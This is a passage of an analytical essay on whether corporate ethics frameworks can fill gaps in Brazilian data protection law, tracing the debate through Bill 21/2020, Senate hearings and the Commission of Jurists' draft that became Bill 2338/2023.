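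Harms to groups are harder to address with individual rights. In the invented example of the 1,000 applicants, the lender wrongly refused 96 better-paid residents, but each of them could see only their own file. Only someone who can compare all the decisions can see the pattern. The LGPD allows collective lawsuits, and the ANPD could audit a whole model. But to test for racial discrimination, an auditor needs to know the applicants' race, and data protection law restricts the use of that information.

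Some systems fall outside data protection law because they use no personal data. A bank might feed its software only average default rates by district and then close its branches where the rates are high. It makes no decision about any identified person, so nobody can invoke the right to review in Article 20, although residents still lose access to credit. Redrafting that right would not help them, because data protection law covers only information about individuals. For such cases, the 2018 article was right that one has to go beyond data protection law.

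Further protections can also be written into law. In 2019 Brazil amended its law on credit registers to ban certain inputs from credit scores, including ethnic origin and a consumer's requests to see their own file. The ban applies even if the consumer never discovers the practice, asks for an explanation or requests a review.

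## Whether ethics can fill the gaps in the law

Data ethics covers some choices that data protection law does not, such as a bank's decision to close its branches in districts with high default rates. Doneda and colleagues adopt the definition of data ethics by Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who divide the field into three parts.

The ethics of data deals with the collection and analysis of large datasets. It includes profiling, discrimination, the re-identification of people in anonymised records, and the privacy of groups as well as individuals. The branch closures are an example of a group privacy problem. The ethics of algorithms concerns how much responsibility designers and data scientists bear as their systems become more complex and independent, and how to audit those systems. The ethics of practices deals with the people and organisations in charge of data, and covers professional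 codes, consent and the reuse of data for a new purpose.

Floridi wanted to move the focus from information to data because some operations affect people without conveying information to anyone. An engineer who discards incomplete records before training a credit model discloses nothing but may change who gets a loan. A company can use the three parts to work out where to look for such problems, but not what to decide about them.

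### Two uses for a corporate framework

Doneda et al. write that legislation does not and should not cover everything. They see two situations in which a company's own ethical framework can help.

The law does not clearly settle some conflicts between values, such as the earlier one between a lender's fairness to individual applicants and their privacy. The LGPD protects people against both discrimination and excessive data collection, but it does not specify how much of one to accept in order to avoid the other. The lender still has to choose, and with agreed values and a review body it should at least choose consistently.

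The other situation is when a company can do more than the law requires. Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade mention social programmes, transparency initiatives and educational campaigns, none of which would help a refused applicant much. A better example arose after they wrote the paper. Brazilian law no longer guarantees a human reviewer for automated decisions, but a lender can still promise one.

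Ethics also has the advantage of speed, because a company can revise its framework as its technology changes, while Brazil's rule on reviewing automated decisions is still years away. The recommendation came from regulators as well as industry. The authors point out that the French data protection authority, CNIL, wanted companies to strengthen their ethics functions, and that its British counterpart recommended ethics boards for larger organisations.

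They also take from CNIL's 2017 report the idea that an ethical standard foreshadows a legal one. People outside SCHUFA objected to its penalty for consumers who asked to see their own data, and Brazil later banned the practice by law. This gives the idea some support, but it is weak evidence that a company's own ethical framework will anticipate the law, because the objection didn't come from the company.

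### The case against ethics alone

Critics call ethical language "ethics washing" when it makes a company look responsible, or keeps regulators away, without changing much. Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that companies were using ethics as a softer alternative to legislation. He set out conditions for a serious ethical commitment, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear account of how the commitment relates to the law. Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted much of the complaint but warned against dismissing moral philosophy because companies had misused it.

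Pinheiro (2024), in *A regulação pela ética e a proposta de marco legal*, concludes that ethics is not enough to regulate AI in Brazil. He teaches at IDP, Mendes's law school, and advises the Chamber of Deputies on legislation. One of his objections is that ethical guidelines are vague. He cites Thilo Hagendorff's comparison of 22 sets of AI guidelines. Nearly all of them suggested that the problems they described had technical solutions, but only two explained any in detail.

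On liability, for example, a guideline can state that a carmaker should be accountable, but that does not settle whether the victim of a self-driving car must prove fault, or who pays for a defect that nobody could have known about when the car went on sale. Pinheiro also stresses that ethics cannot force anyone to comply. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends money on caution may fall behind one that does not.

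Self-regulation can still work in some industries. Pinheiro's example is CONAR, the Brazilian advertising industry's council, which has established norms and tested ways of applying them. He thinks AI lacks both. Similarly, Brent Mittelstadt argues in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI developers have no equivalent to doctors' shared duty to the patient, long professional tradition and risk of losing their licence.

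The record of voluntary commitments is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. On average, the companies earned a little over half the available points. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers relied on company disclosures, so a zero may mean that a company did not disclose its security measures rather than that it had none. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, and this is a problem with promises that nobody inspects.

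A company can also change its principles without anyone's permission. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

### Who enforces a company's framework

Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade never proposed relying on ethics alone. They agree with Pinheiro that ethics is insufficient by itself, so that objection mostly does not apply to their paper.

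Corporate ethics frameworks are open to the objection that companies judge themselves. Doneda and colleagues do not discuss who sits on a review body, whether it can stop a product, or whether it must publish its decisions. The reasons they give for adopting a framework include reputation, growth and brand building. These incentives are real, but they are weakest when a harmful practice is profitable and the public does not know about it.

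The authors come close to what Wagner feared when they suggest that ethics can provide a basis for discussing with regulators whether legal instruments are needed at all. Such discussions may improve a law, but they also let companies offer their ethics frameworks as a reason to delay one. Since Andrade worked for Facebook, the authors should have addressed that risk.

Suppose a lender's ethical framework promises to treat customers fairly, and its software refuses an applicant because of her address. The framework gives her no right of appeal, and the lender itself decides whether it has kept its promise. Brazil's consumer code may help a little, because it binds a business to what it advertises if the information is sufficiently precise. A published promise that an employee will review every refusal might be precise enough, but a promise of fairness almost certainly would not be, so vague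 principles are harder to enforce through the courts.

### Bill 21/2020 and its critics

Brazil's first major AI bill, Bill 21/2020, put much of this reliance on ethics into legislation. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021. The bill made encouraging self-regulation one of its foundations and allowed codes of conduct to serve as indications of compliance. Sectoral bodies would monitor risks and recognise self-regulatory institutions. According to the bill's justification, self-regulation was more suitable than state-imposed rules.

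Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation, objected in a technical note during the debate in the Chamber that the bill had too many principles and too few enforceable duties. It argued that such a statute gives up the power to coerce that distinguishes a law from a code. It still accepted that principles can guide developers and the public while institutions mature, and that legislators can define more specific duties later. Doneda et al. had a similar sequence in mind, and the dispute was largely about whether Brazil was still at the early stage.

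Pinheiro disagrees with the critics of Bill 21/2020. He wants a mixture of corporate ethics, self-regulation under public supervision and conventional state regulation, and finds that the bill provides all three. His evidence that it provides state regulation is thin. He relies mainly on the bill's lists of aims and principles, and on its instruction that sectoral bodies establish rights and duties, which left the hard decisions to those bodies.

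It also assumed that a suitable body would exist. At the hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Reunião 13/05/2022* (2022), Estela Aranha, a member of the Commission of Jurists, pointed out that only ten sectors of the Brazilian economy had regulatory agencies. The Central Bank regulates banks, but a company that uses software to reject job applicants may have no sectoral regulator. Another member, Clara Iglesias Keller, said that principle-based regulation was serving as a pretext for not regulating.

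A statute with penalties can have the same weakness. Fabricio da Mota Alves, who also sat on the commission, cited Brazil's 2014 internet law as a warning. The law contains sanctions but does not specify which body should apply them, so the courts had taken on the task.

### What the authors said in 2022

Three of the four authors spoke at that hearing. Doneda, who had moderated the morning's liability panel, mostly asked questions. When a witness recommended sectoral regulation under common principles, Doneda asked whether those principles would be binding rules or soft law, meaning standards without binding force. He added that AI systems for medical diagnosis were already operating in Brazil with certifications not designed for AI. He was plainly asking what would make the principles effective, though he did not reject soft law.

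Souza regarded charters of ethical principles as valuable, and said that they had multiplied over the previous five years and that it was time to put them into practice. He also said that not every new technology needs a new law, and praised the clause in Bill 21/2020 that encouraged regulatory experiments, impact analyses and sectoral self-regulation. He thought impact assessments should lead to changes in the system under review.

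He suggested that the state could set an example through its purchases. The São Paulo Metro wanted AI to help maintain its rails, but no ready-made product existed, so it commissioned one through a special procurement procedure, with a multidisciplinary team and an independent council of experts to assess the result. Public purchasing partly addresses the question of enforcement, since a public buyer can refuse a system that fails its conditions. However, it does not cover private lenders and employers, and maintaining rails raises fewer ethical problems than making decisions about people.

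Andrade, by then at Meta, accepted that new rules would be necessary but wanted governments to test them before enacting them. He described Open Loop, a programme Meta had created for this purpose. Its organisers recruit AI companies and draft a trial rule with them, academics, regulators and civil society. The companies then apply the rule to their own products and report whether it is clear and workable. The organisers use these reports to improve the rule and advise policymakers. In Europe, ten companies had tested a procedure for assessing AI risks.

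A trial like this can show when engineers cannot follow a rule. It is less suited to showing whether the rule protects anyone, because the evidence comes mainly from companies that volunteered. For example, a lender may find a duty to explain refusals workable even if its customers don't understand the explanations.

On the same panel, Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, called ethical codes important and in some cases perhaps essential, but their effect depends heavily on how engaged companies are. A regulator can strengthen a code, for example by announcing that it will consider compliance when setting penalties. Mattiuzzo argued that flexible tools need a technically capable authority with real powers, and that without effective enforcement the whole effort would probably be wasted. Her argument fills the main gap in the 2018 article while keeping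 its preference for combining ethics and law.

### The commission's draft and Bill 2338/2023

The Senate had asked the Commission of Jurists to prepare a replacement for Bill 21/2020 and two other bills. The commission heard more than 50 experts, received over 100 written contributions and approved its text unanimously. According to Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022), Mendes said when she presented the text that fundamental rights had guided the work, especially liberty, equality and the free development of personality. She and her co-authors had considered nearly the same interests at risk in 2018.

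The draft gave everyone affected by an AI system a set of rights, whatever the system's level of risk. These included the rights to an explanation, to contest significant decisions and to have discriminatory bias corrected, including indirect bias. The draft banned a few uses, such as general social scoring by the state. For high-risk uses, such as credit assessment, recruitment and medical diagnosis, companies would have to keep records, test reliability and take measures against bias.

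Codes of good practice remained, but in a subordinate role. Companies or whole sectors could write them, and a public authority could approve and publish them. Mendes argued that such an authority was needed to receive the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and monitor compliance.

| | Corporate framework in the 2018 article | Bill 21/2020 | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
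| Role of company codes | Complement to the law | Central, and an indication of compliance | Optional, with possible official approval |
| Position of the person affected | No rights under the framework | Mostly general principles | Specific rights against companies and the state |
| Supervision | The company itself | Sectoral bodies | An authority chosen by the executive |
| Penalties | Not discussed | None of its own | Administrative sanctions |

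Under the draft, the refused applicant could have demanded an explanation and challenged the use of her address as a source of indirect bias. The lender would have had to test its model for bias whether or not she complained. Residents who lost their bank branch might also have counted as people affected by an AI system, even if the bank had used no personal data. The right to human participation was less definite because it depended on the context and the state of the technology. The commission had narrowed the question that the 2018 conclusion left open, without fully settling it.

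Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023. In December 2024, the Senate passed an amended version that kept the combination of rights, risk tiers and public supervision, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

The bill then stalled. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week while the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. The agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as rapporteur on 25 August,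 during the election campaign. There are no reports of a vote since, so the bill appears to be still pending in early December 2026.

### Ethics first or law first

Almost everyone in this dispute wants both ethics and law, but they disagree about which should come first. In 2018 Doneda, Mendes, Souza and Andrade proposed starting with ethics and turning its results into legislation where appropriate. Andrade's trials follow that order, and Souza's doubts about new laws fit it fairly well. The draft that Mendes presented reverses the order. It starts with binding rights and duties and uses subordinate codes to work out the details.

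Starting with ethics makes sense when nobody yet knows what harm a technology will do or which rule would prevent it. A premature law may prohibit the wrong thing, and Congress can take years to correct it. But until a law passes, people have no enforceable protection, and companies build products and habits that they will later defend.

A company's refusal to cooperate matters less when the law already sets out its duties. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but the duties the code was meant to explain still applied to Meta because they are in the EU's AI Act. In Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 has not yet passed, so Brazilians have to rely on existing law and companies' voluntary promises.

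Doneda et al. (2018) recommended ethics for situations that the law could not yet regulate. Credit and recruitment no longer fit that description by 2022, when the commission listed them as high-risk uses and wrote specific duties for them. By the article's own criterion, the decisions that most worried Doneda et al. were ready for legislation.
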